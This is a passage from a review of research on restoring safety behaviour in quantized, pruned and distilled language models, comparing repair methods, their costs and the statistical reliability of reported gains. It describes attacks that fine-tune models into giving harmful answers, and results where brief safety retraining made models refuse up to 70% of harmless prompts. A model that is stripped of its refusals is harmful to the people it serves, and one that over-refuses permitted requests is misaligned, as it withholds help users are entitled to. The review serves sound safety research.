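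Their claim that recovery does little harm to general ability needs some qualification. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had already reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy from between 63% and 66% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the repair had little left to damage. In two versions that had received more extensive safety training, the repair also lowered accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen. Guo and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, which is a particular concern when a model learns from a handful of refusals.

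They tested only full-precision models, but their explanation closely resembles the thin-margin account of quantization damage, so a few examples might be enough to restore safety in quantized models too. Heavy pruning is a harder case because it can also damage the model's ability to recognize harmful requests.

### When realignment makes a model less safe

Further training can also reduce safety. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six training methods to make models harmful, then used the same six to repair them. They tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions, with three judge models voting on each answer.

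DPO generally restored the most safety but also reduced utility the most, especially in Llama-3.1. It was not the strongest repair for models that LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning had made harmful.

The repairs backfired mainly when the attack had done little damage. Only one attack, which used a preference-based method called ORPO, made Gemma-2 harmful. When Zhang and colleagues repaired the versions that the other attacks had not made harmful, training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. Repairs also sometimes raised the share of unsafe answers in Llama-3.1 after attacks with DPO or with IA3, which trains very few parameters and had done little damage.

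Many 4-bit models lose little or no safety, and some refuse more often than their originals, so a developer who retrains every quantized model as a precaution could make some of them worse. It is safer to first measure how much safety each model has lost.

QLoRA, the only one of the six methods designed to train an adapter on a quantized model, followed much the same pattern as LoRA. This suggests that starting from a 4-bit model doesn't greatly change realignment, but Zhang and colleagues did not set out to isolate the effect of quantization.

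### Distilled and reasoning models

A distilled model may have no safe earlier version to restore. If the student has a different shape from its teacher, a developer can't subtract one set of weights from the other to make a safety vector. Making the vector from the student alone requires a version of the student that refuses harmful requests, which may never have existed.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured the safety of several distilled models. Most were general models from the Llama and Qwen families that had been trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions gave harmful answers to between 23% and 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench, and a 32-billion-parameter version did so for 27%. The paper describes such rates as notably higher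 than those of ordinary chat models. However, these results don't isolate the effect of distillation, because some of the starting models had never received safety training.

The researchers tested whether these models could still refuse by removing weights that mattered for reasoning. They computed Wanda scores on reasoning problems and on safety examples, then deleted the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety. Wei and colleagues had used the same kind of selection to remove safety while keeping utility, but here it made harmful answers much less common. Deleting a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

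Li, Si and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning habits mask a safety mechanism that still exists. Their control doesn't fully establish this, because deleting weights that rank highly for reasoning damages the model far more than deleting random ones, and a model that can no longer work through a problem may simply fail to produce a harmful answer. They also built the safety examples from AdvBench, which was one of the two test sets.

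The pruned model nevertheless turned out to be a useful training target. In their repair method, SafeReAct, the original model learns to imitate the pruned model's activations on harmful requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{i} \big\lVert h_i(x) - h_i^{\text{pruned}}(x + s) \big\rVert$$

Here h_i(x) denotes the activations at layer i for a harmful request x, and s is a reminder, given only to the pruned model, not to produce harmful content. The sum covers every fifth layer. A second loss keeps the activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the safety loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. It takes 300 steps with a LoRA adapter and needs harmful prompts but no written refusals.

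The table compares SafeReAct with SafeChain, which trains on about 50,000 safe responses written in the style of a reasoning model. OpenThinker-7B is another reasoning model, built on a Qwen chat model. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, and "maths" is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, SafeChain | Harmful, SafeReAct | Maths, original | Maths, SafeChain | Maths, SafeReAct |
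|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33 | 27 | 0 | 88 | 63 | 87 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 45 | 8 | 1 | 92 | 71 | 91 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 23 | 7 | 0 | 94 | 81 | 94 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 | 9 | 0 | 93 | 79 | 91 |

In a test of over-refusal, models repaired with SafeReAct refused at most 4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The JailbreakBench figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose how many weights to prune when they built the target.

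SafeReAct is attractive for compressed models mainly because it derives its target from the damaged model and needs no safe original. In principle, it could train an adapter beside a quantized distilled model, but it would be riskier for a heavily pruned one, which may have lost the weights that SafeReAct is meant to bring back into use. The selection rule also suggests a risk in pruning a reasoning model with only reasoning problems as calibration data. Pruning would then tend to keep the weights that Li, Si and colleagues deleted to make the models safer, and might delete weights that refusal depends on.

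Another option for a distilled model is to apply Q-resafe using answers from a well-aligned teacher. This method compares answers instead of weights, so the two models' weights don't need to have the same shape.

### Coarse grids and sparse patterns

A small correction merged into weights that are already rounded can disappear at the next rounding, but it can survive if a developer adds it before the first rounding. For example, ten weights of 0.055, 0.065 and so on up to 0.145 all become 0.1 when rounded to the nearest 0.1. If the developer first adds 0.03 to each, the three largest pass 0.15 and become 0.2, so the average of the rounded weights rises by the intended 0.03.

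When weights are spread evenly between grid points, adding a correction c smaller than the grid step s makes a share c/s of them round one full step further, which preserves the correction on average. Once the weights are on the grid, rounding removes any correction smaller than s/2.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits would almost certainly erase the repair by Guo and colleagues. With their reported batch size of 8 and five passes through the data, ten examples give about ten updates. Their learning rate was 0.00001, and with Adam, the usual optimizer, each update moves a weight by roughly that much at most, so the total change is around 0.0001 per weight. If the largest weight in a group is 0.07, the 4-bit step is about 0.01, a hundred times as large.

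Keeping the correction in a separate adapter avoids this problem. LSSF's correction has rank r, so it fits in an adapter of that rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a 16-bit adapter of rank 8 adds 1.6% to the memory of the 4-bit weights, and one of rank 64 adds 12.5%. RESTA's safety vector can take the same form if the developer uses LoRA to train the unaligned model. A separate adapter adds some computation whenever the model runs. Q-resafe avoids this extra computation by rounding the correction during training.

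Adding a safety vector to a pruned model loses the benefit of sparsity, because the vector has non-zero values almost everywhere and fills in the zeros left by pruning. A developer could apply the vector only to the surviving weights, but at 50% sparsity this would discard half of the vector.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a hint that partial corrections can work. In a variant of RESTA, they randomly discarded 30% of the changes from fine-tuning and scaled up the rest, which barely affected task performance. But pruning doesn't remove weights at random, and it may have removed many of the ones that a safety correction most needs to change. Here too, a separate adapter would leave the sparse matrix intact.

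### Repair before or after compression?

The rounding example is a reason to repair the full-precision model before compressing it, at least when the developer plans to merge the correction into the weights. This order is also simpler, because standard training software works unmodified and the developer can make several compressed versions from one repaired model.

However, compression can undo the repair. Suppose a few safety examples raise the margin in favour of refusing a request to only 0.1. If rounding then adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula from *The Vulnerability Window* gives a 37% chance that the model will answer the request. If a repair barely restores refusal at full precision, that refusal is therefore a poor guide to how the 4-bit version will behave.

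Repairing a model after compression targets the errors that compression caused. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that, at 3 bits, models gave stereotyped answers to 6% to 21% of the test items on which they had shown no social bias at full precision. As future work, it proposes fine-tuning quantized models on a small set of ambiguous prompts or designing the original safety training to withstand compression.

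Tan and colleagues give a practical argument for combining safety repair with quantization, as Q-realign does. If someone discovers a safety problem after deployment, the developer can quantize the fine-tuned model again with a safety objective instead of repeating the fine-tuning.

Researchers could directly test whether repair works better before or after quantization by repairing one copy of a model at each stage with the same data, then comparing the copies at the same precision. The main experiments on RESTA, Safe LoRA, LSSF and SafeReAct don't include this comparison, so the choice of order is still based mostly on reasoning about rounding and margins.

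## What do repairs cost?

A repaired model may refuse harmless requests or reason less well than before, and the repair may need data, models or hardware that the user lacks. In the published tests, training on short, automatic refusals harmed reasoning most, though later methods recovered much of the loss. Over-refusal is harder to judge because the main papers on repairing compressed models don't measure it.

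### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest and OR-Bench are two common tests of over-refusal. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Another 200 prompts use similar wording but are unsafe, so a good model answers the first set and refuses the second. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts. A language model produced them by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. About 1,000 of the prompts form a hard subset that several strong models refused. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

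Both tests report the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. One answer on XSTest moves that share by 0.4 points, so small differences mean little. OR-Bench is less noisy, but because models filtered its prompts, a careful person might also decline some of the "harmless" ones.

An invented example shows why a repair needs such a test. Each model version below receives 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

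| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | – |
| Compressed | 20 | 5 | 0% |
| Repair A | 6 | 8 | 88% |
| Repair B | 0 | 100 | 125% |

A model given Repair B is useless because it refuses every request, yet it has an attack success rate of zero and the better recovery ratio. A multiple-choice benchmark might not reveal the problem either, because many of them only compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write a reply.

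SafeReAct did well on a test of this kind, but its developers used full-precision models. Chen et al. (Q-resafe), Tan et al. (Q-realign) and Li et al. (Hierarchical Safety Realignment) tested utility but not over-refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* reports that retraining a pruned Qwen model with safety examples returned its refusal rate on harmless prompts to the original model's level, about half. Compression can raise over-refusal before any repair, as it did in Kaya's 4-bit Llama, so a fair test needs scores for the original, compressed and repaired versions.

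The clearest warning about brief retraining comes from a study of a full-precision model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on three safety datasets, using either about 1,000 examples or only ten. The table shows the average share of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests and the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused (100% minus the reported score).

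| Training data | Examples | Safe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 69.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 18.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 56.2% |

Ten examples were enough to restore refusal, as Guo and colleagues also found, but the model then refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless prompts. On XSTest, the models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock sentences from their training data. Training on the full R1-ACT set worked much better, probably because it includes harmless requests that the model assesses and then answers, while the ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests. Repairs that use only a few refusals should therefore also include some alarming but harmless requests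 with proper answers.

### The safety tax on reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability a model loses when it learns to refuse. They trained all the weights of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, each derived from the same Qwen chat model, for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples. Examples in the DirectRefusal dataset contain a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those sampled from SafeChain contain long reasoning before the response.

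The table shows the results for s1.1-32B in per cent. AIME24 has 30 competition maths problems, GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 maths problems. The last column is the share of harmful answers to 1,000 requests.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
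| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered the average test score by only 7.1 points. Just three AIME24 problems account for nearly half of that loss, because the average gives each test equal weight.

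Huang and colleagues describe the loss as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but in the other two models, the loss in reasoning wasn't proportional to the gain in safety. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8.1 points without making it safer (29.5% harmful answers before, 30.5% after). The R1-distilled Qwen-32B lost only 1.0 point, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest this model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, which therefore resembled its own.

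Xie and colleagues, who include the lead author of *Safety Tax*, built a method on this idea. Before training, the model rewrites each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewritten part runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, the method keeps the original text. Then training proceeds as usual. For s1.1-7B, the accuracies (in per cent) were:

| Training data | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average |
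|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the average loss with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. Some of this recovery came with a loss of safety. With DirectRefusal, the share of safe responses to jailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 91.2%, and in a 32-billion-parameter model it fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

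The MMLU-Pro column suggests that the scores measure more than reasoning. Most of its questions offer ten options, so guessing should score about 10%, yet two of the trained models scored 4.3% and 7.6%. They probably often failed to give a recognizable answer, perhaps because they hit the limit of 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Part of the measured drop in scores may therefore come from response length or format, which would be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

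Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training algorithm instead. (They are not the researchers who devised Wanda.) At each step, they compute a gradient g_s for safety and another, g_r, for reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

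For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is −0.6 and the corrected gradient is (0, 0.8). The model still learns from the second component, but the safety update no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. They report better safety and less over-refusal with no loss of general reasoning, in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Their claim to eliminate the safety tax goes further than the mathematics supports, because the correction removes only the first-order effect of a small step, and only for the kinds of reasoning problem in the training data. The method also needs reasoning problems, reinforcement learning and a second model to grade the answers, so it is far more elaborate than the brief repairs for quantized models.

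*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that earlier remedies still left a small loss. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because Xie and colleagues avoided a loss in average reasoning accuracy when they trained a LoRA adapter beside a 4-bit version of s1.1-7B, using rewritten DirectRefusal data. The resulting model's responses were safe 98.7% of the time, and its average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the untrained full-precision model's 57.8%.

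This is encouraging for compressed models, but it doesn't prove that the rewriting was responsible. On all three sets of harmful requests, the comparison row, labelled as ordinary QLoRA training, has exactly the same scores as the model before any safety training. Either that training had no effect or the row describes an untrained model. The adapter itself may have protected the model's reasoning, since it changes the model much less than training every weight does.

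### What broad averages hide

An average over several tests can hide a large drop in one of them. MT-Bench covers eight fields, including maths. If a repair lowered the maths score by 2 points out of 10 and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall by only 0.25. Q-resafe's 4-bit Llama-2 gained 0.49 points overall, but its maths score could still have fallen by that much.

Small losses in accuracy also harm long answers more than short ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 99.5% of the time, and a repair lowers this to 99%. Accuracy on a one-step question falls by half a percentage point, but on a 100-step problem with no chance to correct mistakes, it falls from 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰) to 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). The same applies to code, where one wrong line can make a whole program fail.

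Separate scores for each task are therefore more informative. Tan and colleagues provide some for Q-realign. With the repair, accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.6% in a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on GSM8K's school maths problems, and from 94.1% to 93.0% in a model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. These losses are small, but neither task requires very long answers.

### Time, data and access

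Most of these repairs take little compute. Q-realign took 1.4 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 for a 9-billion-parameter one on A6000 cards, compared with 14.5 and 19.5 hours for the preceding fine-tuning. Panacea, a defence that operates during fine-tuning, added 33.8 hours for the smaller model. Q-realign also needs only 7 gigabytes of memory for that model because it works on one layer at a time, whereas fine-tuning with LoRA took 28. Tan and colleagues state that a single RTX 4090 can handle models of up to 30 billion parameters, though they tested safety only up to 9 billion.

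Training every weight takes far more memory than training a small number of them. Huang and colleagues used 414 gigabytes of memory across eight H200 processors to train on DirectRefusal, although the run lasted only ten minutes. Training on SafeChain, which contains longer reasoning, took 47% more time and slightly more memory.

Hierarchical Safety Realignment requires no training, but finding the important attention heads takes a lot of computation. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers with 28 heads each, so switching off one head at a time means testing 784 altered models. Llama-3.2-Vision has 1,280 heads. Li and colleagues also lacked the computing resources to score that model's weights with 128 examples of each kind, so they used 100.

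Needing the full-precision original can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Someone who downloads a quantized copy of a privately fine-tuned model may not have access to the original, and even if they do, it may not fit on the consumer graphics card that the 4-bit version was meant for. Q-resafe eases this problem because it needs the original, or a substitute such as GPT or Claude, only to generate answers, and a developer can do that once on a rented machine.

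Public datasets contain thousands of harmful prompts, so collecting them is fairly easy. Harmful answers are more awkward to handle. RESTA, for example, requires the developer to train and store a deliberately unsafe copy of the model.

### Why a few restored weights can slow a model down

Processors run faster when weights follow a regular pattern. In the 2:4 format, the software stores only two values from each group of four weights, plus a two-bit position for each. At 16 bits per value, a group takes 36 bits instead of 64, and the processor skips half of the multiplications. For example, the group (0.8, 0, −0.5, 0) becomes the values 0.8 and −0.5 with positions 1 and 3. If a repair restores a weight of 0.3 at position 2, the group has three nonzero values and no longer fits the format.

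The simplest response is to store the affected matrix in the ordinary dense format, which loses the savings in memory and time for that matrix. Other matrices can stay in 2:4 format, so the overall slowdown depends on how widely the restored weights are spread across matrices. Deleting one of the two original weights instead keeps the pattern but may harm utility.

A third option is to keep the restored weights in a separate list and add their contribution when the model runs. Li and colleagues restored roughly 19,000 weights in Qwen2.5-VL with 2:4 pruning. The list would take little more than 100 kilobytes if each weight's value and position took six bytes together. The extra step would still add some delay, because processors handle scattered numbers inefficiently. This matters less with unstructured pruning, which speeds the model up little in the first place.

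Leaving individual weights at 16 bits causes a similar problem in a quantized model. The main version of Critical Weight Protection averages 11.2 bits per weight, and marking which weights stay at 16 bits adds one more bit per weight, for a total of 12.2. When a model serves one user, reading the weights from memory usually takes most of the time. The mixed model could then run at most 16/12.2 = 1.3 times as fast as the original, compared with up to four times for a uniform 4-bit model. Having the 16-bit weights scattered among the others would probably reduce that gain. LLM.int8() mixes precisions more efficiently by keeping whole columns at 16 bits, but a method that selects individual weights can't do this.

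The table compares what the main methods require. "Original" means the full-precision model before compression or fine-tuning.

| Method | Data | Models needed | Training | Hardware and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Safety Realignment | 100–128 harmful requests with refusals, as many harmless | Original | None, but a search over all heads | Breaks 2:4 unless stored separately |
| Critical Weight Protection | Harmful requests, ordinary text, stereotype pairs | Original | None, only gradients | Support for scattered 4- and 16-bit weights |
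| Q-resafe | Prompts without answers | Original or a substitute | DPO | Same format as the quantized model |
| Contrastive Alignment Quantization | 128 Wikipedia samples | Original and pre-trained version | Transformations only | 4-bit arithmetic |
| Q-realign | 1,000 requests for probes, 200 for calibration | Original and fine-tuned model | Scaling and clipping only | 8-bit arithmetic by default |
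| Safety-potential pruning | 128 harmful images and a safety prompt | Unpruned model | None | Little speed gain from scattered zeros |
| RESTA and LSSF | 100–500 harmful examples | Safe model and an unsafe copy | To make the unsafe copy | Separate adapter, or merge before compression |
| Safe LoRA | None | Aligned and unaligned versions | None | Separate adapter, or merge before compression |
| SafeReAct | Harmful prompts, safety examples, reasoning problems | Only the damaged model | 300 steps | Separate adapter, or merge before compression |

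## Are the reported safety gains reliable?

The largest gains are too big to be due to chance. Q-resafe lowered a 4-bit Llama-2's attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% on 520 requests, which means about 210 fewer harmful answers. Many other gains are only a few percentage points, and a different sample of prompts could have erased them. A rate can also change because the judge misreads the answers or because the model has stopped writing sensible text, and adding more prompts fixes neither problem.

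### Sample size and paired tests

Hierarchical Safety Realignment, which copies back a few of the weights that pruning deleted, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's attack success rate on SafeBench from 11.2% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues used 500 prompts, so the number of harmful answers fell from 56 to 45. If the two versions had answered separate random samples of prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

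$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.112 \times 0.888}{500} + \frac{0.090 \times 0.910}{500}} = 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. The *confidence interval*, the range of effects compatible with the data, would run from a 5.9-point improvement to a 1.5-point deterioration.

But both versions answered the same prompts, which allows a sharper *paired* analysis. Prompts on which the two versions behave alike reveal nothing about the difference between them, so only the others count. Let b be the number of prompts that only the pruned model answered harmfully, and c the number that only the repaired model did. Here b − c must be 11. With n prompts, the margin is

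$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

*McNemar's test* then uses only the changed prompts. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as b to c if changes in either direction were equally likely. The table shows four splits that would all produce the published totals.

| Harmful only before repair (b) | Harmful only after repair (c) | Difference and margin, in points | p-value |
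|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 2.2 ± 1.3 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 2.2 ± 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 19 | 2.2 ± 2.7 | 0.15 |
| 51 | 40 | 2.2 ± 3.7 | 0.29 |

The last row shows roughly what we would expect if the two versions' answers were unrelated, so its margin matches the first calculation. One of the upper rows is more plausible because the repair changed only about 7,000 weights. But Li and colleagues report only the totals, so readers can't tell which row applies.

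A paired test can detect very small effects if it includes enough prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applied one to a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a quantized cache and attention, and found a 0.79% drop in accuracy across several datasets (p = 0.00002).

Li and colleagues' results are more convincing together than separately. The repair lowered the attack success rate of all six models on both benchmarks. If it had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of the average rate falling in all six. However, they compared settings on the same benchmarks for at least one model, which makes a fall more likely even if the repair doesn't work. Kaya shows how much a result can shrink on new prompts. On his first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant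 after he corrected for the number of tests.

Jailbreak tests often provide less evidence than their number of prompts suggests. For example, the 2,250 prompts that Hasan and colleagues used come from only 225 harmful tasks. If answers to the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the prompts provide about as much information as 610 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, notes that accounting for repeated answers to the same item can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for paraphrases by resampling whole questions instead of single prompts.

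### Recovery ratios based on a few answers

The recovery ratio divides by the amount of safety lost to compression, so when that loss is small, the divisor is small and uncertain. The counts below show how many harmful answers LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 gave before pruning, after pruning and after the repair, calculated from the rates that Li and colleagues report.

| Test | Prompts | Original | Pruned | Repaired | Recovery ratio |
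|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 500 | 43 | 51 | 46 | 62.5% |
| Ch³Ef | 468 | 80 | 118 | 116 | 5% |

The same repair of the same model looks strong on one test and almost useless on the other. On SafeBench, pruning raised the rate by 1.6 points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points if the samples were independent. The true loss could therefore be zero, leaving nothing to recover. A ratio can also make a tiny change look large. For Qwen2.5-VL pruned with SparseGPT, the 34% ratio comes from four fewer harmful answers out of 968.

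Researchers can estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They draw prompts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the test set. They then recompute the ratio and repeat the process thousands of times. If the interval for the original loss includes zero, it is better to report only the three attack success rates.

### Disagreement between judges

Agnihotri and colleagues report two very different scores for full-precision Qwen3-4B on SORRY-Bench. The model complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests according to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model, and with 35.9% according to the benchmark's own fine-tuned judge. The researchers attribute the difference to the judges, but the two tests also used different selections of requests, 300 in the first and 426 in the second, and the prompt format may have differed too. Both tests suggest that 4-bit rounding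 increased compliance, by an estimated 4.3 points in the first and 8.2 in the second.

Kaya compared his judge model's verdicts with human labels. The judge marked 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Much of the disagreement concerned replies cut off at the 128-token limit. Many of these began with something like a refusal, started to comply and then stopped mid-answer. The judge usually marked a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself, while under the human labels it was enough that the reply had clearly begun to provide it. The judge's verdicts differed from the human labels on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

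The estimated effect of 4-bit quantization on this model also depended on the labels used. It was 6.2 points with the main judge, 11.0 with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and 19.4 with human labels. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Even the human labels are an imperfect reference, because Kaya was the only annotator.

Compression could also make keyword detectors less accurate, because they look for stock phrases that compressed models may use less often. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), Kadadekar's audit, found that quantized models that refused less also tended to lose their standard opening phrases and to write longer, more varied text resembling refusals.

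The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. In one test, Chen and colleagues generated 49 responses to each request with different sampling settings. If an attack counts as successful when any of 49 responses is harmful, a 1% chance per response becomes a 39% attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about relative safety rest on such "apples-to-oranges" comparisons.

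### Incoherent answers and multiple-choice tests

Incoherent text can make a model look more dangerous than it is. 4-bit rounding raised Qwen3-1.7B's measured compliance on SORRY-Bench from 56.7% to 77.6%, while the share of incoherent answers rose from 3.1% to 42%. When someone asked for an insult, for example, the 4-bit model kept repeating a sentence about insinuation.

Agnihotri and colleagues detected incoherence by counting *3-grams*, sequences of three consecutive words or tokens:

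$$R = \frac{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{unique}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

An answer counted as incoherent if R exceeded 30%. The text "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" has seven 3-grams, of which four repeat earlier ones, so R is 4/7, or 57%. The check misses nonsense that doesn't repeat itself, and it can wrongly flag a sensible answer with a repetitive format.

These figures limit how often the 4-bit model could have been both coherent and compliant. The share is 35.6% (77.6 − 42.0) if every incoherent answer was marked as compliant, and 58.0% if as many as possible were marked as non-compliant. The same calculation gives a range of 53.6% to 56.7% for the original model. Coherent compliance therefore rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen by as much as 21 points.

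The opposite error is also possible. If a judge marks gibberish as safe, a repair that damages the model will appear to work.

Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of breakdown altogether, because the model doesn't have to write anything and so can't get stuck in a loop. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's scores in per cent.

| Test | Format | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | Multiple choice | 31.0 | 25.9 |
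| BBQ (social bias) | Multiple choice | 50.4 | 47.8 |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | Multiple choice | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Multiple choice | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| MGSM (maths) | Written | 13.2 | 5.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Written | 42.6 | 23.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Written | 41.5 | 9.2 |

The truthfulness score rose in a model that often could not finish a sensible answer, so multiple-choice results are poor evidence that a compressed or repaired model still behaves safely in conversation.

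Agnihotri and colleagues mainly claim that quantization affects abilities and safeguards unevenly, which they call *jagged robustness*. Their evidence is weaker for the larger Qwen3-4B. Quantizing this model to 4 bits raised its compliance by 11.0 percentage points on DeceptionBench, which asks models to deceive, but by only 4.3 points on SORRY-Bench. They suggest that DeceptionBench is more sensitive because its requests are subtler. But with 300 prompts per test, the 6.7-point gap between the increases has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance could explain it. They ran each test once and acknowledge that, without confidence intervals, small differences are hard to distinguish from noise.

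### Answer flips hidden by averages

A compressed model's average accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted *flips*, answers that compression changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When they pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda, flips on the MMLU knowledge test rose steadily with sparsity while accuracy barely changed.

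Gains and losses nearly cancel out, which seems odd because a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways, while a wrong answer can become right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on MMLU, this difference averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 13.2% of the model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

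The same cancellation can occur in safety tests. If a repair makes a model refuse 20 requests it used to answer and answer 20 it used to refuse, the attack success rate stays the same. The model is still less safe if the requests it now answers are more dangerous than the ones it now refuses.

But a flip count needs a baseline: how often the label changes between two runs of the same model. Kaya sampled replies twice from the full-precision model, starting each reply with a few compliant tokens. The judge's label differed between the two runs for 15.1% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% with Llama-3.2-3B. Between the full-precision and 4-bit versions, it differed for 18.1% and 19.4%, respectively. Most of these changes therefore reflect sampling randomness, and the increase over the baseline was not statistically significant in either model.

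Dutta and colleagues also recommend measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which correlated closely with flips on MMLU. However, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered configurations and found that the same divergence corresponds to fewer changed token choices on maths problems than on ordinary text. A divergence measured on Wikipedia articles is therefore an unreliable guide to how many refusals changed, and can't replace counting them.

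### Does sampling temperature make quantization worse?

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. If a refusal token scores 2 points higher than an answering token and there are no other candidates, the model refuses with probability σ(2/T), which is 98.2% at T = 0.5 and 88.1% at T = 1. At T = 0, it always chooses the highest-scoring token. Since quantization can also shrink the refusal token's lead, quantization and a higher temperature might amplify each other's effects.

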